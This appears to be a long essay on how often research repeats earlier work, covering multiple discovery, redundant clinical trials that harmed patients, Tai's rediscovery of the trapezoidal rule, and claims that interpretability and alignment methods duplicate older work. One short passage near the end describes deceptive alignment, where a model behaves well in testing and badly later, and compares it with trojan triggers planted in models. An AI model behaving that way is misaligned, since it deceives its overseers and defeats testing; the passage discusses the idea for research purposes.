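Experienced researchers' remarks about newcomers broadly agree with the model. Nanda lists redoing finished work among the common mistakes in mechanistic interpretability, and says there is much less excuse for it now that AI can do literature reviews. Nanda also warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. johnswentworth's impression, from admittedly very limited data, is that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. That fits a model in which learning the first half of a field's knowledge barely improves the odds, but supports it only weakly, because newcomers also spend those years learning judgement and technical skills.

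A newcomer can ask a mentor instead of waiting for her own k to rise. If the mentor knows 90% of the closed questions and can't answer hers either, the 810 closed possibilities fall to about 81, and the chance that her question is open rises from 11% to 55%. That would be a larger rise than the failed search produced in the table, and the mentor may also know of unpublished results. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda advises people to rely on a mentor for their first project or two and read only a few key papers, since getting to know a literature well takes time.

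Mentors can also report a question as closed when it isn't. Radford Neal, commenting on johnswentworth's post, worried that a newcomer who keeps hearing "that won't work because of Y" will stop looking for flaws in Y. johnswentworth replied that mentees in the post's training programme get little direct feedback on their ideas, so that they don't get used to deferring, and that they learn to look for the holes in their own plans. A newcomer who is told that an idea won't work because of Y can ask where the argument for Y is written down, and check it.

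## Rediscovery in science: how common it is and what it costs

Sociologists have tried for about a century to measure how often researchers repeat one another's work, and medical researchers have measured some of the harm this does. Their figures are easy to misread because people use "duplication" for at least four different things.

### Four kinds of repetition

The four kinds differ in whether the earlier result was available, in print or by asking someone, when the later work began, and in whether the later researcher knew about it.

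| Kind | Was the earlier result available? | Did the later researcher know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous discovery | No | No |
| Late rediscovery | Yes | No |
| Deliberate replication | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming | Yes | Sometimes |

The telephone is a famous case of simultaneous discovery. Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on it on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office (Potter, 2025, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*). Work like Gray's seems wasteful only in hindsight, because neither man could have looked the invention up when he started.

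Late rediscovery is the clearest waste of effort, because the researcher could have read the answer or asked for it. A deliberate replication checks an earlier result, and it wastes effort only if earlier checks had already settled the matter. Renaming an existing idea, which alignment researchers are often accused of, may not repeat any work. It does almost no harm to the person who does it, but later readers who search for one name miss what others wrote under the other.

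Most counts of repetition combine discoveries made at about the same time with rediscoveries made years later. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiples" for both (Merton, 1963, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*), so a count of multiples does not measure how many projects were wasted.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. For example, four astronomers in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, and at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway.

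Merton had collected about 260 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. He noticed that the idea had itself been discovered repeatedly. Observers including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein had remarked on it over the previous century and a half, but hardly anyone had taken it further.

Merton argued in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, so only discoveries made once need explaining. Part of his evidence was Henry Cavendish's many unpublished discoveries, which other people later made again. But as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, lists of such cases show only that multiple discovery is possible. Nobody compiled a matching list of all the discoveries that one person made alone, so we can't tell from these lists how common multiple discovery is.

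Another objection is that the lists treat loosely similar results as the same. Ogburn and Thomas say that four people independently formulated the law of conservation of energy in 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn concluded in 1959 that no two of the people usually credited had said the same thing. They had supplied pieces of a theory that others later put together, and only someone who already knew the theory would see one discovery in all their papers.

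Lawyers have had a similar argument about patents. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claims that most major technologies were invented by several people at almost the same time, which would be a reason to grant far fewer patents. A reply on the patent-law website IPWatchdog, *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), says that none of the examples it examines was nearly simultaneous.

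Potter's essay, which covers about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970, shows how much the rate of multiple invention depends on what counts as inventing something. If a workable description or a serious failed attempt counts, 105 of the inventions (55%) had more than one inventor. If only successes and near-successes count, 72 (38%) did. The transistor, for example, qualifies only under the broader definition, because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

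Two discoveries may match clearly without being independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's. Potter tried to exclude such cases and admits that some of these decisions were judgement calls.

### Asking scientists whether someone got there first

A survey avoids some of these problems because it starts with scientists rather than famous discoveries. In spring 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published one of their discoveries before they could. *Competition in Science* (1974) reports that more than 60% said yes, and about a third worried it would happen to their current work.

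The 60% covers whole careers. To estimate the risk for a single project, Clancy uses a different answer from the same survey. When Hagstrom asked scientists about their current research, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to it. If the scientists were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. The two figures are compatible, since a scientist who faced that risk on each of 40 projects would have about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

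Records from structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide a more objective count. These scientists usually have to deposit each structure in a shared data bank before they publish it, so the records show when two teams were working on the same protein. Clancy reports that Hill and Stein examined the records for 1999 to 2017 and found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins.

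The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares that number with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of 0.02%. Differences in what each study counts as a match probably explain as much of the gap between 2.9% and 0.02% as any difference between biologists and inventors.

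The risk is higher for important questions. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was cited more were also more likely to have lost a race. Obviously important questions attract more people, which also helps to explain why the rates among Potter's historic inventions are so high.

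Nearly all these figures concern simultaneous discovery. Late rediscovery is harder to count because researchers who find the earlier result halfway through usually drop the project without telling anyone, and those who never find it don't know they have repeated it.

Before 2000 the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, which could take years. It then began to publish most of them 18 months after filing. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues, who found that earlier publication led to 5 to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Some inventors had evidently been repeating others' work because they couldn't see it. But most of the overlap remained, either because inventors didn't search well or because they deliberately claimed more than they had invented.

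### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use computers to look for repeated discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analysed more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if each had independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They conclude that breakthroughs are usually multiple discoveries, as Merton said. But two papers can displace the same older paper without containing the same result, so this test is even looser than the one Ogburn and Thomas used.

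The disruption index, the citation measure that Li and colleagues used, can also miss real cases. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one of two matching papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as relying on older work, which can hide the breakthrough altogether. The paper's definition of a simultaneous breakthrough is broader than repeated discovery, because it includes authors who spread one breakthrough over several of their own papers as well as scientists who independently make the same discovery.

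In artificial intelligence, by contrast, *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) confirmed only one simultaneous discovery among papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. It started with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that had no authors in common and seemed to influence later work in similar ways. Filtering left 162 pairs, and only four of those, including the confirmed case, were on the same topic.

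They suggest that preprints explain the low count of parallel discoveries. AI researchers post their work online as soon as it is ready, so the slower of two groups reads the faster group's paper and cites it. Two parallel discoveries then look like one discovery and a follow-up. If this is right, the low count is a poor measure of how many groups were doing the same work, and it leaves out every project that a group abandoned after seeing the other's preprint.

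*More of the same?* (2026) compared papers in eight fields with earlier papers from the same field. Between 2015 and 2020, about 0.43% of the text in an average paper closely matched a passage in the earlier ones, and by 2025 this had risen to 1.34%. People reviewed a sample of 176 matched pairs, and only about 7% of the later papers cited the earlier one. These figures are weak evidence that unacknowledged repetition has increased, because two papers can share a passage about methods and report different results, and AI writing tools may be making papers sound alike.

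### What repetition has cost patients

In most fields, rediscovery harms the researchers. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, reports that the team that comes second in a structural biology race receives 21% fewer citations than the winner. It also reports that teams in more competitive races rush and produce worse results. In medicine, rediscovery may also harm people who volunteered for a trial.

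Before doctors start a randomized trial of a treatment, they ought to know what earlier trials of it found. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, checked whether reports of new trials cited the earlier ones. They took 227 published analyses that each combined at least four trials of a treatment, for a total of 1,523 trials from 1963 to 2004. The median report cited 21% of the earlier trials it could have cited.

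The median report cited two earlier trials, no matter how many there were. Of the 1,101 reports of trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. Robinson and Goodman acknowledge that some researchers may have known about the earlier trials but not cited them.

Cumulative meta-analysis shows more directly whether a trial was necessary. A statistician adds the trials of a treatment one at a time in order of date, recalculates the combined result after each, and looks for the point at which the answer became clear. Lau and colleagues did this in 1992 for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it saved lives. Researchers ran another 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, over the next 15 years, and these barely changed the estimated benefit.

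Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, reviewed many later analyses of this kind. They note that the early ones also showed that medical textbooks had overlooked strong evidence from trials. But before the ninth streptokinase trial, the evidence lay in eight separate reports that nobody had yet combined in this way. The researchers who ran that trial made a mistake closer to the one Swanson found in the research on fish oil than to overlooking a published proof.

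A recent example concerns spinal manipulation for chronic low back pain. *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (2026) used a stricter version of the method, which accounts for the added risk of a false positive from retesting the data after every trial. It found that the evidence on pain and on patients' ability to function was already conclusive in early 2002. In the most extreme comparison, researchers had run 28 more trials with 3,097 participants by 2024.

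Such trials harm patients mainly because the comparison group goes without the treatment. Neither group is at an obvious disadvantage while nobody knows whether the treatment works, but once it is known to work, the doctors running the trial are withholding something that could save lives.

Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, estimated the harm from redundant trials in patients with a severe kind of heart attack. They searched for trials in mainland China that compared one of four standard treatments, such as reopening the blocked artery, with a placebo or with nothing extra. They called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients more than a year after Chinese guidelines made the treatment routine. Of 983 trials, 775 were redundant.

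About half of the redundant trials reported deaths and other serious events. Jia and colleagues compared the rate of these events in the two groups of each trial and used the difference to estimate how many the lack of treatment had caused. Among the 18,819 patients who went without the treatment, they estimated 3,305 extra events, including 1,091 deaths, or almost six deaths for every hundred patients.

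These numbers are better evidence of the harm repetition can do than of why it happens. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the treatments were in national guidelines, although very few of the reports cited guidelines or earlier reviews. Chinese hospitals used publications to decide whom to promote, which gave doctors a reason to run trials with predictable results. Some of the reports are so similar that Jia and colleagues suspect they were made up. If those trials never took place, no patients went untreated in them, and the estimate is too high.

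Ignoring earlier trials can also expose people to known dangers. Fierce Biotech's *Ignoring past trial data is unethical* reports that, in rare cases, volunteers have died because researchers didn't know that an earlier study had documented a treatment's risks. Sometimes the earlier results were never published. *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* (2026) warns that when surgeons don't publish their failures, others are left to repeat them on new patients.

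Some late trials are useful. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time* points out that a combined result can be statistically significant for a while and then lose significance when larger and better trials arrive. Surgical equipment and technique also change, so an old answer may no longer apply. The study of spinal manipulation didn't account for the quality of the early trials, so some of the 28 later ones may have been worth running.

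Clinical researchers now cite earlier evidence more often, perhaps partly because some funders and journals ask for a review of it. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that, among 4,003 trial reports, the share citing a systematic review (a thorough survey of existing studies) rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% since 2020. But researchers can duplicate reviews too. *Natural product extracts for ischemic stroke* (2026) classified 47 of 55 reviews of two herbal treatments as repeats of earlier reviews.

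### Tai's method for the area under a curve

Late rediscovery is usually much less dangerous than this. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper by Mary Tai that presented as new a mathematical model for finding the area under a glucose curve. Its method was the trapezoidal rule, which many people learn at school.

Doctors who suspect diabetes may give a patient a sugary drink and measure the glucose in the blood several times over the next two hours. Plotted against time, the readings form a curve, and the area under it measures how much glucose the body was exposed to in total. To estimate the area, one can join neighbouring readings with straight lines, which divides it into upright strips with sloping tops. Each strip is a trapezium (a trapezoid in American English), and its area is its width multiplied by the average of its two heights:

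area = sum of (t₂ − t₁) × (g₁ + g₂) / 2

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of two neighbouring readings, and g₁ and g₂ are the glucose levels at those times. Suppose a patient's readings are 90 at the start, 150 after 30 minutes, 130 after 60 and 100 after 120. The strips have areas of 30 × 120, 30 × 140 and 60 × 115, for a total of 14,700.

Tai divided each strip into a rectangle with a triangle on top. The first strip has a rectangle of 2,700 and a triangle of 900, which again makes 3,600. In her abstract, quoted in *Scooped … by Newton and Leibniz*, she says that "Tai's model" works when the readings are unevenly spaced, whereas other formulas require equal intervals. The trapezoidal rule also works with uneven intervals, as the last strip in the example shows.

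Readers noticed, and in October 1994 the journal printed several of their letters, including "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule" by Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson. In her reply in the same issue, quoted in the online discussion *Medical researcher discovers integration, gets 75 citations*, Tai said she had needed to calculate such an area in 1981 as a doctoral student at Columbia University. She had looked at several alternatives and then worked out the method in front of her statistical adviser. She called the idea behind it common sense. She explained that colleagues had since begun using the method under her name and wanted a publication they could cite.

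Tai's case is both a late rediscovery and a renaming, and it shows that many people can miss a well-known result. A statistical adviser watched her derive the method, colleagues used it for years, and the journal accepted the paper. Perhaps some of them recognised the rule and thought it too obvious to mention. Any of them could have found it in a calculus textbook, but only if they looked up how to approximate an integral. They might not have found it by searching for glucose curves.

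The correction did little to stop people citing Tai's paper. Cook (2010), in *you can be a hero with a simple idea*, repeats a count of 137 citations for the paper and three for the correction. Porter (2011), in *was trapezoid rule invented in 1994*, found 143 citations the following May and said he had used the rule at school in 1993.

Those citations suggest that the paper met a need. In *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) wrote that many researchers in the field seemed unclear about how to calculate and use these areas. Mathematicians had answered the question long before, but many diabetes researchers still had a gap in their own knowledge. A paper explaining the trapezoidal rule under its usual name would have filled that gap just as well and led readers to everything else mathematicians know about the rule, including how large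 its errors can be.

### What rediscovery is good for

Merton thought that people were too quick to call duplication wasteful. One competent person will solve a routine problem and a second adds little, but several attempts at a hard problem make a solution more likely. Suppose that each group working on a problem has an independent 30% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66% with three groups and 97% with ten. An eleventh adds less than one percentage point, so a sensible number of groups lies somewhere between one and ten. A funder who paid for only one group to avoid duplication might end up with no solution.

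This argument applies only while the problem is unsolved. A late rediscovery can't make a solution more likely, since one already exists, but Merton gives two reasons why it may still be useful. First, a published result can go unnoticed, and a second discovery gives the field another chance to hear of it. The Polish theorem that MacIver and his friend rediscovered had gone unnoticed in this way. Second, two people who reach the same result independently help to confirm it, although Merton adds that scientists have sometimes made the same mistake independently.

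A repeated finding is stronger confirmation if the researcher didn't know about the earlier result. Someone who expects a particular answer may keep checking a measurement that differs from it until the two are closer, but immediately accept one that agrees. In 1974 the physicist Richard Feynman gave the well-known example of Robert Millikan's early measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly too low. Later physicists' values rose gradually instead of jumping to the right figure. Feynman thought they had looked harder for errors when their results were far from Millikan's. A researcher who knows about the earlier work can guard against this bias by having a colleague hide the key numbers until the analysis is finished. She can also compare the two results afterwards, which someone who never learns of the earlier work can't do.

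A second discoverer may also explain the result better. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a fast method for calculating the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. *Gauss and the History of the Fast Fourier Transform* (Heideman, Johnson and Burrus, 1984) describes how Carl Friedrich Gauss had found essentially the same method in about 1805. But he wrote it in Latin, in unusual notation, and it was published only after his death. Cooley and Tukey worked out how the number of steps grows with the length of the signal and presented the method in a form that suited computers. Engineers gained far more from their paper than they would have from a translation of Gauss. Not knowing Gauss's version may have helped Cooley and Tukey, since his notation couldn't influence theirs, but they could also have read Gauss and then improved on him.

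Of the benefits of rediscovery, learning depends most on not having seen the answer. Educational psychologists have tested this in experiments on "productive failure". In a typical experiment, one group of students has to invent a way to measure which of several footballers scores most consistently, before they have learned about standard deviation. Most of them fail, and the teacher then explains the standard method. Another group gets the explanation first and the problem afterwards.

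Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies with 166 comparisons between students who tried a problem before being taught and students who were taught first. Those who tried the problem first did better on later tests by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51), so the average student in this group would score higher than about 64% of those taught first. The advantage was between 0.37 and 0.58 standard deviations in the studies that followed the principles of productive failure most closely. The results favoured teaching first for children in roughly the second to fifth years of school, and for general skills that don't belong to one subject.

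Sinha and Kapur also corrected for unpublished studies, which raised the estimated effect from 0.36 to 0.87. Such corrections usually make an effect smaller, so the uncorrected figure seems a safer guide.

These experiments support attempting a problem before reading its solution, but not skipping the literature search altogether. Every student eventually received the correct answer, usually after an attempt lasting an hour or so. A researcher who works for six months on a solved problem and never finds the earlier solution misses that part of the process. She can know that a solution exists, as long as she doesn't read it too soon. For example, she can ask a colleague whether anyone has solved the problem, without asking how, then work on it for a few days before reading the paper.

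## Alignment results said to repeat earlier work

It was easy to show that Tai had repeated earlier work, because her formula and the trapezoidal rule give the same area for any set of readings. Similar accusations against alignment researchers are harder to judge. A critic usually points to an older idea that resembles the new one, but the two may share only a subject or a method. The later work is a rediscovery only if it reaches the same result and the researchers didn't know about the earlier work.

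Many of the accusations concern mechanistic interpretability. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made several of them in a series of posts in 2023. Casper thought alignment researchers were too quick to start a line of work under a new name, and so lost touch with people already studying the same thing.

### Superposition and entangled representations

Many neurons in neural networks respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes the networks harder to understand. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and others, calls such neurons "polysemantic" and describes one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the same network, one neuron detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah's team named this "superposition" and suggested that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars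 and dogs seldom appear together.

Casper compared this with research on "disentangled" representations, which dates from about 2012. If photographs of faces differ in lighting and camera angle, the same numbers in an entangled representation change with both. Disentanglement researchers try to train networks in which each number tracks only one such factor. According to Casper, two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and the new vocabulary had cut younger researchers off from useful older methods.

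The people Casper criticised knew about the older work. *Zoom In* describes polysemantic neurons as essentially the problem that disentanglement researchers study, but cites none of their papers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They trace it to a 2016 paper on word meanings and compare it at length with disentanglement, neuroscience and a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing.

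They did add something, as the smallest possible case shows. Suppose a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number h and then recover both. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise positive. The network can store them with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂

It can then recover them with ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

x₁′ = ReLU(h)
x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

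If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, the network recovers both values exactly. It makes a mistake only when both features are active. For example, if x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, it recovers 0.3 and 0. When each feature is independently active 1% of the time, both are active in one input out of 10,000. A network that stored only x₁ would lose x₂ in one input out of 100.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn such arrangements. One network had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. Networks without the ReLU step never did this. As far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network before.

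Elhage and colleagues also recognised a connection to older work in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. Theorems from that field imply that a network storing n features, each active with probability p, needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to n × p × log(1/p). Recognising the connection let them adapt this limit instead of deriving their own.

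Another reply to Casper is that disentanglement researchers have mostly studied an easier problem. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical network 10,000 neurons wide. If the network represents only ten features, each spread across many neurons, rotating the coordinates can give every feature its own axis. If it represents a million features, no rotation can, because there are only 10,000 axes. According to the post, work on disentanglement almost always assumes the first case. Its author admits having looked at that literature only briefly, so this defence is weaker than it seems.

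In an interview with Daniel Filan, Casper gave an example of a problem caused by the separation. In 2022 a team at Anthropic designed a component that makes neurons compete, so that fewer of them respond to any one input. Neuroscientists call such competition lateral inhibition. Casper said that disentanglement researchers already knew it was useful and had several other methods too. Filan pointed out that the Anthropic paper mentions lateral inhibition by name. Casper agreed that the team probably knew the older work, and said he was more concerned about readers who follow a few well-known laboratories and never see the alternatives. His concern is plausible, but it rests on his impression of what people in the field talk about.

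Other readers doubted that the search for precedents was fair, because a critic with hindsight can find a precedent for almost any paper. They also noted that nobody had produced an older paper on entanglement that made the same points with similar experiments. Casper answered that the confusion and redundant work that followed were a bigger problem than any missing citation.

One reader defended reinvention, arguing that nobody can work out every consequence of what they already know, so restating an idea may lead people to conclusions they would otherwise have missed. The reader added that working out an idea again teaches a person how to produce similar ideas. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but thought it had done more harm than good in this case.

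In the interview with Filan, Casper suggested a better argument for having two vocabularies. In the 1930s Alan Turing described computation as the steps of a simple machine, while Alonzo Church described it with a notation for functions, the lambda calculus. Computer scientists have learned more from having both. But Turing soon proved that the two descriptions cover exactly the same computations, so people could carry results from one to the other. Two vocabularies are much less useful without such a translation.

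In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that neuroscientists might be using the word "distributed" for two separate properties of a neural code. He takes an example from a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe, in which a brain has to represent four shapes in four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape; eight, one for each shape and one for each colour; or four, with a different on-off pattern for each of the sixteen combinations. Neuroscientists might describe these codes as increasingly distributed, but the eight-neuron code combines independent features, whereas the four-neuron code packs in more items than it has neurons. Olah does not claim that this distinction is new, since someone in neuroscience may already have drawn it, and he asks readers to send him references.

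### Sparse autoencoders and word vectors

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers would like to separate them again. The most popular tool for this since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations (the numbers that a model computes internally) as a sum of a few standard patterns:

v ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ

Here v is the list of activations, the a's are the patterns and the c's are their weights. There are more patterns than numbers in v, but for any one input, nearly all the weights are zero. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise.

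The same equation appears in earlier research on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match), is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. They recovered the senses with an established technique called sparse coding, using about 2,000 patterns that they called discourse atoms. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that the clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" should both lie close to an atom for clothing. It adds that, according to Arora and colleagues, the method did about as well at representing word senses as a competent non-native speaker of English.

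Elhage and colleagues named this 2016 paper as the earliest reference to superposition they knew of. They also described sparse coding as probably the most natural way to find the hidden features. People who built sparse autoencoders on this work applied an old method to a new purpose. A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, but a language model's activations depend on the whole passage. Researchers can also change a feature while the model is running and see how its output changes.

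The field could have learned more from the older work's failures. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that critics of word vectors soon found that some of the vectors' interesting properties had little to do with how models behaved. A sparse autoencoder can mislead in the same way, by finding a pattern that makes sense to a person but that the model doesn't use. Researchers have since called for testing these patterns by intervention, a precaution the earlier criticism would have suggested from the start.

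### Steering vectors

Word vectors are also a precursor of steering vectors. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Similarly, an experimenter can add a steering vector to a language model's activations as the model generates text, which changes the text's tone or subject.

Nishant Subramani and colleagues published a paper in 2022 that used optimisation to search for a steering vector that would make a model produce a particular sentence. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues, from the alignment community, published a simpler method. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the steering vector. Their paper's title includes the words "without optimization", and they acknowledged that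 others had steered models by adding vectors before. They improved a known method by finding a steering vector with less computation.

A larger paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations, also from 2023, drew a sharper complaint. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel, praised its importance but said it failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. A baseline is an existing method that a new one is compared with, and leaving out a good one can make an advance look larger than it is. The complaint is therefore about the paper's evidence as well as credit for earlier work.

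### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a network cause a particular output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an example with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one position in one layer with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

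In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited this technique to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), often called the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two teams, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) applies mediation analysis, a method from the study of cause and effect, to neural networks. A medical researcher might use this method to ask how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure and how much comes by other routes. Vig's team treated a network's neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between words) as possible routes from the input to the output, and used the method to find which ones were responsible for gender bias.

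The ROME paper credits Vig's team with showing that mediation analysis suits this kind of problem, and compares one of its own findings with theirs. It also varied the method by scrambling the model's input with random noise, then restoring the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. This identified particular layers that seemed to store facts, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle, and the paper went on to edit those facts.

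So the ROME team didn't rediscover patching. A 2022 guide to the field gave the team credit by mistake, which Nanda soon corrected. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, calls patching a variant of causal mediation analysis and cites Vig's paper. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. Readers of the 2022 guide may have missed the theory behind the method. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only when components A and B are both active. Represent this as A × B, where each component is 1 in the source run and 0 in the run that the experimenter patches. Patching A alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, and patching B alone gives 0 × 1 = 0, so both components look irrelevant although together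 they produce the answer.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows the general form of this problem by rederiving patching from mediation analysis. Patching measures a component's own effect mixed with its interactions with other components. In a much-studied part of the GPT-2 language model, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others.

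Reading Vig's paper might not have prevented this, because Vig's team measured the same quantity. The helpful step was to return to the theory both groups had borrowed from. Still, a researcher who knows that patching is a form of mediation analysis is more likely to take that step than one who thinks patching first appeared in 2022.

### Causal scrubbing and a forgotten citation

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Geiger's team developed a way to test such explanations. They would run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations thought to hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the explanation is right, the network should answer 12, because it is adding 3 to 9.

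In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method called causal scrubbing. It also replaces activations, but only with ones that the explanation treats as equivalent. In the example, the replacement could come from a run on 0, 3 and 9, because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2. Causal scrubbing then checks whether the network still answers 6, whereas Geiger's test checks whether the output changes as predicted.

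The post that announced causal scrubbing did not cite Geiger. When a reader of Casper's criticisms suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort, someone replied on behalf of the team that they had known Geiger's work well before writing the post and considered it importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it. The team hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

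People accused of ignorance have a reason to say that they knew all along, but the researchers also admitted a mistake in their reply, and the two tests do differ. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that researchers didn't know about earlier work. Robinson and Goodman had the same reservation about clinical trials that didn't cite earlier trials. The omission still matters because readers of the post won't learn about Geiger's work from it.

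*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later described causal scrubbing, patching, sparse autoencoders and steering within a single mathematical framework. The older theory did not already contain them all. It could not represent a feature that shares its neurons with other features, as features in superposition usually do, so Geiger and colleagues had to extend it.

### Three weaker accusations

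Casper also argued that mechanistic interpretability amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs for a given task. To explain a network, a researcher has to propose an algorithm it might be using, which is a form of writing a program. One reader thought it far too strong to call this reinvention. Another pointed out that people in the field already compared their work with reverse engineering software. Casper acknowledged that program synthesis struggles with large problems, so interpretability researchers could find tools and warnings in its literature but not a finished answer.

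Another accusation was mainly about a name. In the 2022 paper "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", Collin Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, without telling it which were which. The classifier learned from pairs of contradictory statements, whose probabilities of being true should add up to one. They called this method contrast-consistent search. Casper pointed out that training a classifier on activations was already called probing, and that others had trained probes without labels. He described these objections as nitpicks, but someone looking for work on probes could easily miss a paper with that title.

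Casper also compared deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing and badly later, with trojans, hidden triggers for bad behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. Methods for finding one may help find the other, and Casper believed that many alignment researchers already understood the connection. A reader objected that deception depends on how a model reasons and may not produce a clear change in behaviour.

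### Debate and formal argumentation

Outside interpretability, critics have mostly complained that alignment research neglects neighbouring fields. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which gave the more useful and truthful information. The researchers hoped that people could judge a debate about a question they couldn't answer alone.

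By 2018, researchers on formal argumentation had studied debates between software agents for about two decades. They write rules for what each side may do. If one agent asserts that a bridge is safe, for example, the rules may let the other challenge the claim and then require the first to give a reason or withdraw it. The researchers also define when a debate ends, who has won and which claims the participants should accept. Critics complain that the 2018 paper mentioned none of this research.

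Irving and colleagues asked whether training AI systems to win debates would make them honest, even when the judge knew much less than they did. They used computational complexity theory to argue that, with ideal debaters, a judge could reach correct answers to much harder questions than the judge could solve alone. Their question differs from those studied in formal argumentation, and their result doesn't repeat one from that field.

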